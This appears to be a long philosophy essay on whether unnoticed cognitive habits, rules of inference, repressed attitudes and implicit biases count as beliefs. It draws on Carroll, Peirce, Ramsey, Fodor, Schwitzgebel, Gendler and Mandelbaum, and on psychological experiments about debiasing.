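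One older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss comes closer to showing a mistake about belief. Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played them sounds that were supposedly their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up before electric shocks but not when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and knew they were not heartbeats. But when they were asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no change. Nisbett and Wilson think they had unknowingly concluded that they were less afraid than they had thought. That is possible, but they may just have been willing to try. Approaching a snake and rating one's fear of snakes are also different measures, and one may pick up a small change that the other misses.

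The interpretive view is therefore not established, and its defenders must explain why a person seems able to say what she believes about Trenton without effort or recent behaviour to go on. Carruthers can appeal to the silent sentence, but Mandelbaum has less to appeal to if he relies on behaviour alone.

If people do learn their beliefs from their behaviour, however, a condition that demanded introspective access would exclude nearly every belief anyone has, because introspective access rules out such inference. Sydney, for example, would not count as believing that there was beer in the fridge. On Carruthers's version, a person who interprets her own silent speech is using evidence that nobody else has. A defender of the condition could accept that as a kind of private access, but she would have to give up the claim that the access is direct. Minimal accessibility is not affected either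 way, since Sydney can use her belief to get a beer even if she has no idea how she knows that she has it.

### Unnoticed and unnoticeable

In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn distinguish thoughts that people push out of awareness from the much larger part of the mind that is simply inaccessible to consciousness. They think inaccessibility is the more common reason people fail to know themselves, and their examples include processes involved in perception, learning to move, personality and attitudes. If they are right, many habits are hidden from introspection without having been repressed. People could still discover these habits by other means.

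People can also learn about their habits the way experimenters do. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by counting choices, and they could have shown the shoppers the numbers. A shopper who still doubted the effect could have had a friend rearrange some identical stockings every day for a month and kept a record of her choices. She would then have learned of her habit as the chess player did, from evidence that anyone could use. It would be hard to show by experiment that a person can never learn of her own habit, because she could usually use the same method that revealed it to the experimenter.

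It is reasonable to believe that people usually don't notice many of their habits while acting on them, and that they often misjudge what those habits contribute. It is also plausible that people are unaware of *most* of their habits of thought, but nobody has counted those. There is much less evidence for habits that a person could never notice in any way. The most convincing examples are still states like the record of binocular disparity or the stored rules of grammar, and even these are inaccessible only to introspection, since a vision scientist can learn what her own visual system registers.

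This makes the original difficulty less severe than it looked. The states most firmly closed to introspection are also the ones hardly anyone wants to call beliefs, for the reasons Stich and Evans gave. The harder cases are habits like the chess player's in version B, which she has not noticed but could discover. Her habit meets the accessibility condition if a belief only has to be discoverable by some route, but not if she must be able to report it when asked, at least until she has counted her games. Even then, she may be able to report only that she has the habit.

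## Inference habits and the difference between a rule and a premise

Most of the habits discussed so far that might not be beliefs are ones people don't notice. Another reason to deny that every cognitive habit is a belief applies even to habits people can describe exactly. It rests on a regress that Lewis Carroll described in his 1895 comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to the dialogue, report that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

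### Achilles and the Tortoise

Achilles writes down three statements based on a proof in Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B. He does not accept that Z must be true if they are, and he challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement:

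- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C down with the others. But he still doesn't accept Z. He now accepts three statements instead of two, and he asks why anyone who accepts those three must accept Z. Achilles says that it follows from them, so the Tortoise has him write that down as well:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

E comes after D. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise says there are several million to go.

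Most people who accept A and B simply conclude Z. Suppose we explain this by saying that they also believe C and use it as a premise. We then have to explain how they get from A, B and C to Z, and adding a belief in D, or any further premise, raises the same problem. Since people do draw conclusions, they must sometimes move from what they believe to something new without relying on a further belief that the move is allowed. They make the move out of habit, and in that inference the habit works as a rule, not as a premise.

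Logicians build the distinction between rules and premises into their systems. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* concludes that even perfect axioms are not enough without rules for deducing things from them. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took Carroll's dialogue to show that learning to infer is "learning to do something" as well as learning how propositions are related.

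The regress shows that some habit must work as a rule, but not which one. In *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey's Philosophy*, Morelli (2025) discusses Ramsey's example of a person who habitually passes from the opinion that a toadstool is yellow to the opinion that it is unwholesome. She may believe that all yellow toadstools are unwholesome and combine this with what she sees, or she may go straight from "yellow" to "unwholesome" without any general belief. In the first case she still needs a rule, but it is a general rule of logic that has nothing to do with toadstools.

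We could test which description is right by giving her the same information in a different order. Suppose a reliable friend tells her that the toadstool in a covered basket is wholesome. If she believes that all yellow toadstools are unwholesome, she can conclude that this one isn't yellow. If she has only the rule, she can conclude nothing, because the rule applies only when she thinks a toadstool is yellow. She might have a second rule that lets her infer that a wholesome toadstool isn't yellow, and others for advising her children and choosing what color to paint a poisonous toadstool in a picture. The more of these rules she has, the less reason there is to deny that she has the belief.

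### Peirce's guiding principles

Peirce described habits of inference eighteen years before Carroll's dialogue. In *The Fixation of Belief*, he says that some habit of mind, inborn or acquired, determines which conclusion we draw from given premises. We can state this habit as a proposition, which he calls the guiding principle of the inference. In his example, someone sees a spinning copper disk quickly stop between the poles of a magnet and infers that every copper disk will do the same. The guiding principle is that whatever holds for one piece of copper holds for any other. Peirce thinks this principle is much safer for copper than for brass, presumably because brass is an alloy and its composition varies.

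The fact that a person makes this inference does not show that she believes the guiding principle. She would probably reject it as Peirce states it, since one piece of copper may weigh a pound and have turned green while another weighs an ounce and is still bright. She would want to limit the principle to certain properties and might struggle to say which, but her inference about the disks was good before she tried. Other principles also fit that inference, such as one about copper disks only, and we cannot tell from the inference alone which of them she is supposed to have believed.

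A guiding principle states what has to be true for a habit to be reliable. For Peirce, a habit of inference is good if it generally leads from true premises to true conclusions, whether or not we feel any impulse to accept them. We can assess the habits of creatures with few or no beliefs in the same way. Evans's rat avoids a food that once made it ill, and we can write its habit as "Food that has made a rat ill will do so again." This may well be true, and if so, it explains why the habit is useful to rats. But writing the habit down does not give the rat a belief about the food, if Evans was right that it has none.

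Peirce also describes a habit that many people know they have and would not defend. He says that most of us are more hopeful than logic would justify, and that a lifetime of disappointment does not usually change this. The guiding principle would be something like "When there is nothing to go on, things will turn out well." A man whose builders have always been late may reject this principle, give counterexamples, and still expect his new kitchen to be ready by Easter. He believes that the kitchen will be ready, but there is little reason to add that he believes the principle, since he notices the habit easily and rejects the principle whenever he considers it.

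Some habits are hard to turn into beliefs. Kato (2016), in *Propositional Attitudes from a Peircean Viewpoint*, imagines two men who look at a star and believe that it is Hesperus. Charles then thinks that it is the planet Venus, while William, who loves Greek myths, thinks that it is the son of Eos. Kato uses the example to argue that a belief cannot be one fixed disposition to act, shared by everyone who holds it.

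Now suppose that each man knows both the astronomy and the myth. They then differ only in which of their beliefs comes to mind. We could write William's habit as an instruction, "Think of the myths first," but the instruction would be useless to him unless another habit brought it to mind at the right moment.

### Ramsey's rules for judging

Peirce held that habits of inference take us from one belief to another. In *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929 and published posthumously in his *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), Ramsey argued that having a general belief consists partly in having such habits.

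Ramsey distinguishes two kinds of general claim. "Everyone in Cambridge voted" covers a limited area, and someone who believes it believes, in effect, a long list of particular things. "Arsenic is poisonous" and "All men are mortal" have no such limit. Ramsey compares an ordinary belief to a map of the surrounding country that we steer by. We can add as much detail as we like, but we couldn't steer by a map that went on forever, and our journey would be over before we needed its remoter parts.

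On Ramsey's account, the belief that all men are mortal consists of a general statement and a habit of forming particular beliefs. The believer says that all men are mortal, and whenever she meets a man, she takes him to be mortal. He concludes that such generalisations are "not judgments but rules for judging", of the form "If I meet a man, I shall regard him as mortal." Nobody can negate such a rule, he says, but someone can disagree with it by not adopting it.

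This allows for several attitudes besides belief. Someone may never have considered whether all men are mortal, or may have considered it and found it unproven. He may think that a certain type of man would be immortal if there were one, or that he has met an immortal man.

Ramsey says the habit results from the statement. But people can also acquire such a habit without making any statement. For example, a nurse who has worked with newborns for twenty years might look at a baby and think, "This one is getting ill." She is usually right, and she can report this belief, act on it and defend it to a doctor. But she has never said anything of the form "All babies that look like *this* are getting ill," and she couldn't say what "this" is.

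On Ramsey's account, she has one of the two parts of a general belief. If a colleague could help her put the rest into words, we might say she very nearly has the belief. But if she responds to a combination of colour, movement and sound so complicated that neither she nor anyone else could state it, she has only a habit of arriving at particular beliefs. She cannot accept the generalisation, doubt it or reject it because of a counterexample. The only attitude on Ramsey's list that she can have towards it is never having considered it.

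The hospital can still judge whether her habit is good. As Morelli explains, Ramsey thought we should praise or blame a habit of thought according to whether the opinions it produces are mostly true. Neither the nurse nor the hospital needs to know the generalisation to check whether those opinions are mostly true.

### The queen that comes out early

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could then expect to chase the queen around the board. But although the program represented many things, it contained no representation that its queen should come out early. Dennett used the example against Jerry Fodor's theory of belief, which Kato summarises as the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation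 of it that plays a certain role in causing behaviour. If the program can believe something it does not represent, perhaps people can too.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the rules a system runs on from the data it represents. A chess program has to represent positions, because its computations work on those representations, but it may or may not represent its rules. If it looks up "Get the queen out early" as a step in choosing a move, it represents that rule. The program in Dennett's example apparently doesn't, so the thought that the queen should come out early never occurs in it, and Fodor's theory does not require the program to represent that thought.

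Carroll's regress supports this reply. A program could look up some of its rules, but if it had to look up every rule before using it, it would also have to look up the rule for looking up rules. So it must be able to apply some rules without looking them up.

Even so, Fodor's distinction doesn't quite fit the example, because "Get the queen out early" need not be one of the program's rules, either. Suppose the program prefers positions in which its pieces attack many squares. It often moves the queen out early because she can attack more squares than any other piece. The designer has then described a result of the program's rules. We could test his description in positions where bringing the queen out early would reduce the number of squares under attack. If the program doesn't move her in those positions, its opponents will predict it better by saying that it thinks it should attack many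 squares. Dennett could accept this correction and still say that the better description attributes a belief. Fodor would ask whether the program represents that it should attack many squares.

It also matters which part of a system has a representation. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, describes Fodor's 1968 proposal for explaining skills such as playing the piano, on which parts of an information-processing system contain propositions, maxims or instructions. We attribute those contents to the parts, not to the whole person. A pianist's motor system might then carry information about how the speed of her movements relates to their size, although she could not use it to pass a mechanics exam. So finding a rule represented in part of a system would not settle whether the system believes it.

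### Tacit belief

Fodor's theory needs some account of tacit belief, because people believe that Ronald McDonald was not the president but can hardly have stored a separate representation for every such belief. The account should count this as a belief without counting every habit of inference as one. Philosophers have tried at least three approaches.

One approach is that people tacitly believe whatever follows from their explicit beliefs. Drayson notes that models of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, suggest this. It works well for someone who believes that Paris is both the capital of France and home to the Louvre, since she surely also believes that Paris is home to the Louvre. But it gives an odd result for the Tortoise. Statement C is a truth of logic, so it follows from any beliefs. On this approach, then, he tacitly believed C before Achilles wrote it down, along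 with D, E and the rest. He also tacitly believed Z, since it follows from A and B, although the difficulty was that he wouldn't accept it.

We could count only the *obvious* consequences of a person's beliefs as her tacit beliefs. What is obvious to her depends on which inferences she habitually makes, so her habits help determine what she tacitly believes. But this account gives us no reason to count the habits themselves as beliefs.

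On another view, people tacitly believe whatever they would accept as soon as they considered it. Robert Audi objected in 1994 that being disposed to form a belief is different from already having it. The same difficulty arose with the men who might have noticed the girl's larger pupils if Hess had asked about them, and it arises for rules too. If someone asks the woman with the copper disk whether what is true of one piece of copper is true of another, she may say yes, say no or ask for a definition. Whatever she answers, she could be forming a new opinion about the principle, and her earlier inference would be the same.

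Mark Crimmins suggested in 1992 that someone tacitly believes a thing if it is as if she explicitly believed it. His account comes closest to what we need. We all act, speak and reason as if we had stored the fact that Ronald McDonald was not the president. The man waiting for his kitchen expects things to go well as if he believed the hopeful principle, but he doesn't talk or argue as if he believed it. It is harder to say how close the resemblance has to be. If similar behaviour in one kind of situation is enough, the chess program would count as tacitly believing that queens should come out early, and the rat as tacitly believing that the food was poisonous. If we require a resemblance across many situations, the account excludes both, but only because we have brought back Evans's demand that a belief be usable for many purposes.

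### Could a rule be a belief of another kind?

There is a good objection to using Carroll's regress against the view that all cognitive habits are beliefs. The regress starts only if believing C means having C available as another premise. If believing C is instead being ready to infer Z from A and B, then someone who makes that inference believes C without having to consult it, and no regress starts. On this account, the Tortoise does not really believe C, because he agrees to it but does not infer Z.

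The regress shows that some habits do not serve as premises, but it takes a further argument to show that those habits are not beliefs, so the objection succeeds against any attempt to draw that conclusion from the regress alone. Commentators on Ramsey have a similar disagreement about his distinction between judgments and rules for judging. Morelli reports that Richard Holton and Huw Price deny that the distinction is significant, since Ramsey thinks that all beliefs are dispositions and using a map is a disposition too. Cheryl Misak replies that the dispositions are of different kinds, because a belief about a particular thing disposes us to act, whereas a general belief disposes us to acquire other beliefs. Soroush Marouzi also thinks that the difference is one of kind. Morelli agrees with Misak and Marouzi, and adds that a map guides us partly by representing how things are, while a rule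 does not work by representing anything.

Misak's distinction lets us call a rule a special kind of belief, so it doesn't answer the objection by itself. But treating a habit of inference as a belief complicates our account of bad reasoning. A student knows that if it has rained, the street is wet. She sees a wet street and concludes that it must have rained. If her habit is a belief, she believes that this form of argument is valid. Her teacher mentions a burst pipe, and she sees at once that the argument is invalid. The next week she makes the same mistake about a different street. It is simpler to say that she changed her mind about the argument but kept the habit than to say that she gave up the belief and got it back, or held it all week alongside its opposite. People can change their minds and relapse, but nothing has given her a new reason to think that the argument is valid.

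A readiness to go from one sort of starting point to one sort of conclusion is therefore not enough for belief. It lacks most of the uses that a belief in the corresponding proposition would have, as the example of the covered basket showed. If we called it a belief anyway, we would also have to decide what William believes because he thinks of the myths first. The habit theorist would still need to distinguish William's habit from his belief that the star is Hesperus.

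Some habits of inference are beliefs, though, or at least closely tied to them. A physicist may generalize from one copper disk to all the others without thinking about it. When a colleague objects, she may state a suitably limited principle, defend it and use it to plan the next experiment. The same belief could then work first as a rule and later as a premise. The regress requires only that something else work as a rule while the belief is used as a premise.

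### Rule 17

In version C, the chess player looks at the pawns, the clock and her opponent's recent moves, and concludes, "No, not that one." Rule 17, which is too complicated for her to grasp, describes how she gets from what she sees to that conclusion, so it is a guiding principle in Peirce's sense. A program can print out Rule 17, but we can also print out a guiding principle for the rat.

On Ramsey's account, the chess player has a habit of forming particular beliefs about exchanges and could not state a general rule about them. Ramsey noticed a related difficulty about laws that we know of but cannot state. He imagined hearing that a man has discovered a law about how springs stretch, without hearing what the law is. We can say that the man believes a law and that the law is true, but we cannot adopt his attitude to it. The chess player is in much the same position when she trusts the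 program. She can believe that Rule 17 is a good rule, but she can't use that belief to decide about the next exchange. She doesn't know what the rule is, so she still decides by habit.

Fodor's distinction gives a similar result. She has to represent the position in front of her, but she need not represent Rule 17. If a dozen simpler preferences produce the pattern, Rule 17 may not even be a rule she uses, just as "Get the queen out early" was not a rule used by the program that favored attacking many squares. One of the simpler preferences might still be a belief, for instance that a player who has just blundered will soon blunder again.

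Some of the approaches that Drayson describes would let us attribute more to the player herself. On one, people believe things relative to a purpose, so she believes Rule 17 only for the purpose of choosing exchanges. We can talk this way, but choosing exchanges is all the habit did anyway. Another comes from Jason Stanley, who suggests that a pianist can know "this is the way to play Moon River" even if she cannot describe what she does. The chess player could likewise say, "This is how to handle knights," while she plays, and that would be an accessible belief of hers. But she would be pointing to her way of playing, as she could point to someone else's, and that would not make her believe Rule 17.

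The covered basket test applies here too. We could show her the pawns and the clock from a game she has forgotten, and tell her that she refused an exchange. Someone who could use Rule 17 as a premise might then work out what kind of move her opponent had just made, but she very probably can't. In version B, where her habit is simply to keep her knights, she may do better. If she sees a master give up a knight for a bishop, she may conclude that he had a special reason and look for it. She would then be using the value of knights as a premise, though she might not put it that way.

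Suppose, finally, that the player in version C acquires an extraordinary memory, reads the many pages and can hold them all in mind, so that she now has access to everything in Rule 17. She may come to believe that the exchanges it forbids are bad, or decide that it is wrong about endings. But in her next game she may think "No, not that one" long before she has gone through the first page in her head. She has gained a belief about exchanges, but she still chooses her moves by the old habit, as she did when she could not understand the rule.

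## Repressed beliefs and implicit bias as test cases

In *The Unconscious* (1915), Sigmund Freud observed that telling a patient about an idea she has repressed makes no difference at first. She then has the idea in two forms, as something her doctor told her and as the old unconscious memory, and being told does not remove the repression. Similarly, the chess player who has memorised Rule 17 has a new grasp of the rule that does not replace the old habit. But Freud thought that something was holding his patient's old idea back and that it could become conscious with further treatment, whereas nothing is holding Rule 17 back.

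### Repression

According to Freud, people repress an idea because being aware of it would be painful. The idea stays active and affects them indirectly, through dreams, slips of the tongue and symptoms. Keeping it out of awareness takes continual effort, which the analyst encounters as resistance when the conversation nears the subject. Freud distinguished repressed ideas from "preconscious" ones, such as the belief about Trenton, which a person simply isn't thinking about at the moment. He was more interested in repressed wishes than repressed beliefs, and psychologists still dispute how often anything like repression happens. But his theory describes one way a person could have a belief and be unable to access it.

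In *Habituation and First-Person Authority*, Webber (2015) discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Moran. A woman in psychoanalysis becomes convinced, partly by the analyst and partly by the evidence, that she believes her sibling has betrayed her. Yet when she thinks about what her sibling did, she concludes that there was no betrayal, or that she can't tell. Webber explains that she can sincerely deny having the belief because people usually answer the question "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true, and in her case this method gives the wrong answer.

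Suppose she also checks her sibling's stories with a cousin, keeps her good news from him, and quietly leaves him out of her will. These actions serve different aims, so her state passes the test that Evans's rat fails. It also affects some of her judgments, such as whether he is exaggerating, but she can't use it to judge that he betrayed her. If we are willing to call a state with a few gaps a belief, we have strong reason to call this one a belief.

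Stich's clause about blocking was meant for such cases. The woman's belief is blocked, rather than closed to her from the start like the record of binocular disparity, because she avoids the topic as well as being unable to find the belief. She changes the subject when her cousin mentions the family business, and she forgets her appointment the week after the analyst brings it up. People don't show this avoidance when a vision scientist asks them about disparity.

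Her resistance starts only near this subject, so whatever causes it must respond to what the belief is about. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre objected that a censor has to know what it is repressing, so the person must be aware of it after all. But a mechanism could respond to her rising distress regardless of its cause, as a fuse cuts off a current regardless of what the current powers.

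The woman's belief would still differ from the record of disparity even if nothing ever lifted the block, perhaps because she died before the analysis succeeded or because nobody discovered a treatment that would have worked. The difference lies in how her mind is arranged now. She has the usual route from opinions about people to conscious judgments about them, even if it stays blocked.

But "nothing will ever lift it" might instead mean that awareness would require connections her mind never had, as with the stored rules of grammar. In that case, there is no block. Freud's theory includes a case that comes close. He supposed that repression begins with a "primal" stage, in which an idea is kept out of consciousness from the outset. Since the person was never aware of the idea, we can't point to past awareness as evidence that it is blocked. We would need some other sign that her mind is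 working to keep it out, and without one, the idea would be no different in this respect from the record of disparity.

Even a genuine block removes much of the value of access. Peirce thought that awareness of our beliefs lets us criticise them. While the block lasts, the woman can't re-examine her belief that her sibling betrayed her, because as far as she can tell she believes he didn't. She can only take the analyst's word that she has the belief and make allowances for it, as the chess player does with her knights.

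### Juliet

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a case in which the troublesome state need not be hidden. Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks at a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, although her black students make such remarks as often as the others. When she helps hire an office manager, a black applicant has to give her more evidence of ability than a white one. These reactions also affect her grading.

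Psychologists would say that Juliet has an implicit bias. The word "implicit" often causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* explains that it can describe either a way of measuring attitudes that relies as little as possible on introspection or the mental processes that affect such measurements. Webber points out that the Implicit Association Test is an implicit test of associations, not a test of implicit associations. A person may be quite familiar with a bias that the test detects in them.

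Schwitzgebel allows that Juliet may be perfectly aware of her reactions and try to correct them. This is realistic, since people can often predict their own scores on implicit bias tests. So her case, as it stands, does not settle whether a belief must be accessible. It is about whether to go by what a person judges or how she reacts when the two disagree.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler go by Juliet's judgment and hold that she simply believes that the races are equally intelligent. Zimmerman considers a man who absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be. If the man believed that the bin was still there, we might call him ignorant or argue with him about it, but here it would be silly to do either. Gendler argues that beliefs respond to evidence. Juliet would change her opinion if the research changed, whereas her reactions stay the same however much research she reads.

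Schwitzgebel replies that the contrast is too sharp. When he starts parking somewhere new, he soon sets off in the new direction without thinking, so habits respond to evidence too. Juliet's opinion may also respond less to evidence than she supposes, because it is connected to her politics, and many liberals would be slow to give it up if good evidence against it appeared. Marley-Payne adds the case of a man who says there is nothing wrong with eating meat. No description of a slaughterhouse would change what he says, though a visit to one would. Marley-Payne also cites an experiment in which basketball experts predicted a game less accurately if they first had to analyse their reasons.

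At the other extreme, we could say that Juliet believes what her reactions suggest. The philosopher David Hunter thinks people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they themselves judge false. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view. If one black student is advising another about whether to take Juliet's class, "She doesn't think we're as smart as the white students" is fair warning. But that description leaves out what she would defend in an argument and her shock when other people say racist things.

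Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing in equality, because he holds a dispositional account of belief and she has only some of the dispositions that go with that belief. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when he has just printed something. There is no good one-word answer to whether the computer is stable, even though we can say exactly when it crashes.

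He prefers this to saying that Juliet switches between two beliefs, because that view leaves open what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor intelligence. She can also have both attitudes at once. She might agree with every word of the conclusion of a black student's essay defending racial equality and still give the essay a lower grade than it deserves.

Schwitzgebel (2017) also argues, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, that where the facts let us draw the boundaries of "belief" in more than one place, we should consider which would do us the most good. If a sincere judgment were enough for belief, people could satisfy themselves that they had the right beliefs about equality without looking at how they treat anyone. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who says that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as professors, and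 says it condescendingly to a man clearing tables. This is a good reason to pay attention to Daniel's behaviour, but a weaker reason to deny that he believes what he says, since we could also tell him that having the right beliefs is not enough.

### Alief

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, agrees that something besides belief must explain the reactions, and calls it an alief. In one of her examples, tourists step onto a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They believe it is safe, or they would not step onto it, but many tremble and cling to the sides. In another, Gendler has left her wallet at home and borrows cash from a friend. While explaining that she doesn't have her wallet, she searches her bag for it so she can put the money away.

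An alief combines a way of representing things, a feeling and an impulse to act, all linked by association. The tourist sees a drop, feels afraid and starts to retreat. Features of the surroundings set off all three together, whether or not the person is conscious of them, and they affect her behaviour without having to combine with a desire first. Gendler argues that this is not ordinary doubt or forgetting, since she was thinking quite clearly that her wallet was at home when she started to look for it.

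Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, doubt that we need a new kind of mental state here. They point out that everyone knows fear and disgust can persist even when we know a thing is harmless. People who refuse to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, another of Gendler's examples, are disgusted by it, and it is not clear what we add by saying that they "alieve" it to be filthy.

Alief also fits Juliet less well than the tourists. As Schwitzgebel notes, the tourists depart from their belief in a few narrow ways. Juliet's reactions include conclusions about particular people, such as that an applicant is probably not up to the job, and she uses these conclusions to decide whom to hire. It seems unlikely that a mere association between a face and a feeling would have so many consequences.

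### What changes a bias

We can test whether a bias is an association or a belief by seeing what changes it. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, reasons that an association should change through counterconditioning (pairing its object with something of the opposite kind) or extinction (no longer presenting the two things together), but not through argument. He thinks that implicit biases do respond to argument and logic, and that they are unconscious beliefs.

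Several experiments support him. Briñol, Petty and McCaslin (2009) gave students strong or weak arguments for hiring more black professors. The strong arguments improved their implicit attitudes towards black people more than the weak ones did, provided that the students had reason to think carefully. Gawronski, Walther and Blank (2005) had people learn who liked and disliked whom among a set of strangers. On an implicit measure, people came to favour a stranger if he was disliked by someone they themselves disliked. If only associations mattered, linking the stranger with both a disliked person and that person's dislike should have made him look worse. The result is easier to explain if people reasoned that their enemy's enemy was their friend.

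Mann and Ferguson (2015) told participants about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things, and participants formed a bad impression of him on implicit measures. Across seven experiments, their implicit attitudes reversed when they learned that the houses had been on fire and the precious things were children. A single sentence had changed what the earlier facts meant, which is hard to do by conditioning.

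Other experiments suggest the opposite. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) ran four experiments with imaginary groups. In the first two, people acquired an implicit preference for one group as soon as the experimenters asked them to suppose that it was good and the other bad. In the other two, the experimenters tried to reverse newly formed preferences. People easily reversed what they said about the groups, but their implicit preferences hardly changed.

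The psychologists Yoav Bar-Anan and Tal Moran (2013) showed people some creatures that stopped an unpleasant noise and others that stopped pleasant music. When asked, people said they preferred the creatures that stopped the noise, but on three implicit measures they preferred the ones that stopped the music. They seem to have registered that these creatures and the music went together, without registering that the creatures stopped it.

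In a blog post, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, the philosopher Neil Levy agrees with Mandelbaum that some of the data show more than association, because the attitudes take part in something like inference. But he thinks they respond too patchily to a person's other mental states to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements", a state between an association and a belief. The label suits these experiments quite well, because a preference that someone acquires from a supposition, and keeps when the supposition changes, reflects only some of the person's information.

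In *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, Madva (2016) distinguishes implicit attitudes from beliefs more precisely. He argues that beliefs must be sensitive to logical form, so that "not" and "if" make a difference to what a person concludes, whereas implicit attitudes seem sensitive only to the order in which people see, hear or think of things. This would explain the case of the creatures that stopped the music, but not the case of the burning houses. Madva admits that the research has gaps and is inconclusive.

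Studies of actual racial bias do not settle the matter. Lai and colleagues (2014) tested 17 brief ways of reducing an implicit preference for white over black people, with 17,021 participants. Eight worked, but asking people to think about egalitarian values did not, which fits Levy's view better than Mandelbaum's. In a later study with 6,321 participants (Lai and colleagues, 2016), all nine methods tested reduced the preference immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. Some of these methods used conditioning, so the result also poses a problem for the view that a bias is an association and that a little conditioning will remove it.

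Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants and found that implicit measures change, but usually not by much. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, raises another difficulty for Mandelbaum's test. Even if argument can change a bias without changing any associations, associations could still play a part in the bias, so both of the simple views could be wrong.

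On present evidence, "patchy" fairly describes how these attitudes respond to reasons. But a patchy state may still be a belief. The man who will not listen to descriptions of slaughterhouses, for example, has a patchy belief about meat. Levy needs a threshold beyond which a state is too patchy to be a belief, and the experiments don't show where that threshold is.

### The case against dispositions

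Mandelbaum has another reason for thinking Juliet has a racist belief as well as an egalitarian one. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold that a belief is a stored mental representation, which a person can have or lack whether or not it seems natural to say they believe it. They think Juliet stores two contradictory beliefs in different fragments of her memory, and that she consults one when she plans or speaks, while the other affects her quick reactions. They claim that this explains the pattern in her behaviour that Schwitzgebel describes.

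They argue that dispositions are poor explanations of behaviour. A glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Similarly, a disposition to act leads to action only when some event sets it off, and they think this event is the activation of a representation. If Schwitzgebel says the cause is whatever underlies the disposition, they reply that this will turn out to be a representation too.

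In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's simplest example, people who have to pick out the spades and clubs from a deck of cards are faster and more accurate than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups are disposed to pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that the second group represents the task with extra negations. Schwitzgebel could say that believing the second description just is being disposed to do the task slowly, but that would not explain why they are slower.

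They also describe an experiment on unconscious inference. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and were then shown a "3" too briefly to notice it, which made them quicker to respond to an 8. Showing them an "8" did not make them quicker to respond to a 3, though one might expect it to if they had merely linked the numbers. So some unconscious processes are sensitive to "if", although this does not show that biases are.

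Some of their other evidence is weaker. They rely on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people change their beliefs to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. In a 1959 experiment, people who received $1 for telling others that a boring task was fun later rated the task more highly than people who received $20. A recent attempt to replicate a version of this method failed, which should make us cautious. In another method, people rank some items, choose between two that they ranked about equally, and then rank the chosen one higher. Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because the choice is itself evidence of which item a person preferred all along.

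A habit theorist can accept that representations explain the card sorting, since habits have causes inside us and Peirce had no reason to deny it. She can add that storing a representation is not enough for belief, since the early visual system stores many of them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree, and they distinguish beliefs from other attitudes by the psychological laws that govern how people acquire, store and change them. These laws describe what a state tends to do, so both sides need to say which tendencies make a state a belief. They disagree mainly about whether those tendencies are visible in behaviour and experience or only in the laboratory.

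### One body of dispositions

Crane and Farkas think that nearly everyone in this debate, including Schwitzgebel, Gendler and Mandelbaum, wrongly assumes that we can pick out the part of Juliet's unconscious mind that concerns her beliefs about race, and then ask what it is. They hold that the unconscious mind is a single complex of dispositions, which they call the Worldview, and that it does not divide into separate beliefs, or even into beliefs as distinct from desires and feelings.

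Juliet might choose white students for a special class because she enjoys their company more, while thinking them no cleverer than anyone else. That would still be unjust, but it need not involve a belief that black students are less intelligent. Or her likes and dislikes might play no part in the choice, and she might be undecided about whether black students are less intelligent. Crane and Farkas say we can try both explanations and see which is more helpful, but that there may be nothing in Juliet that makes one of them correct.

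Crane and Farkas think that when people say what someone believes, they give a simplified model of her dispositions, as a scientist might do for the weather. People do the same when they say what they themselves believe. Crane and Farkas describe Sally, who knows that dairy cows suffer but keeps buying milk. She sometimes picks the carton that promises kind treatment, but never looks into the details. If she thinks it over, she may conclude that she never really believed that cows mattered enough to change her habits. Or she may conclude, from the same facts about herself, that she does think buying milk is wrong and will become a vegan. Crane and Farkas deny that there is always a fact about whether she has discovered what she believed or made up her mind.

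The accessibility condition was supposed to settle whether a particular hidden habit is a belief. If Crane and Farkas are right, there may be no particular habit to ask about, only a person whom we can describe more or less well. Becoming aware of a belief would also partly involve giving it a definite shape, so access would not always mean finding something that was already there. When the chess player in version B plays through her endings and decides that she prefers knights, we may be wrong to insist that she either found an old belief or formed a new one.

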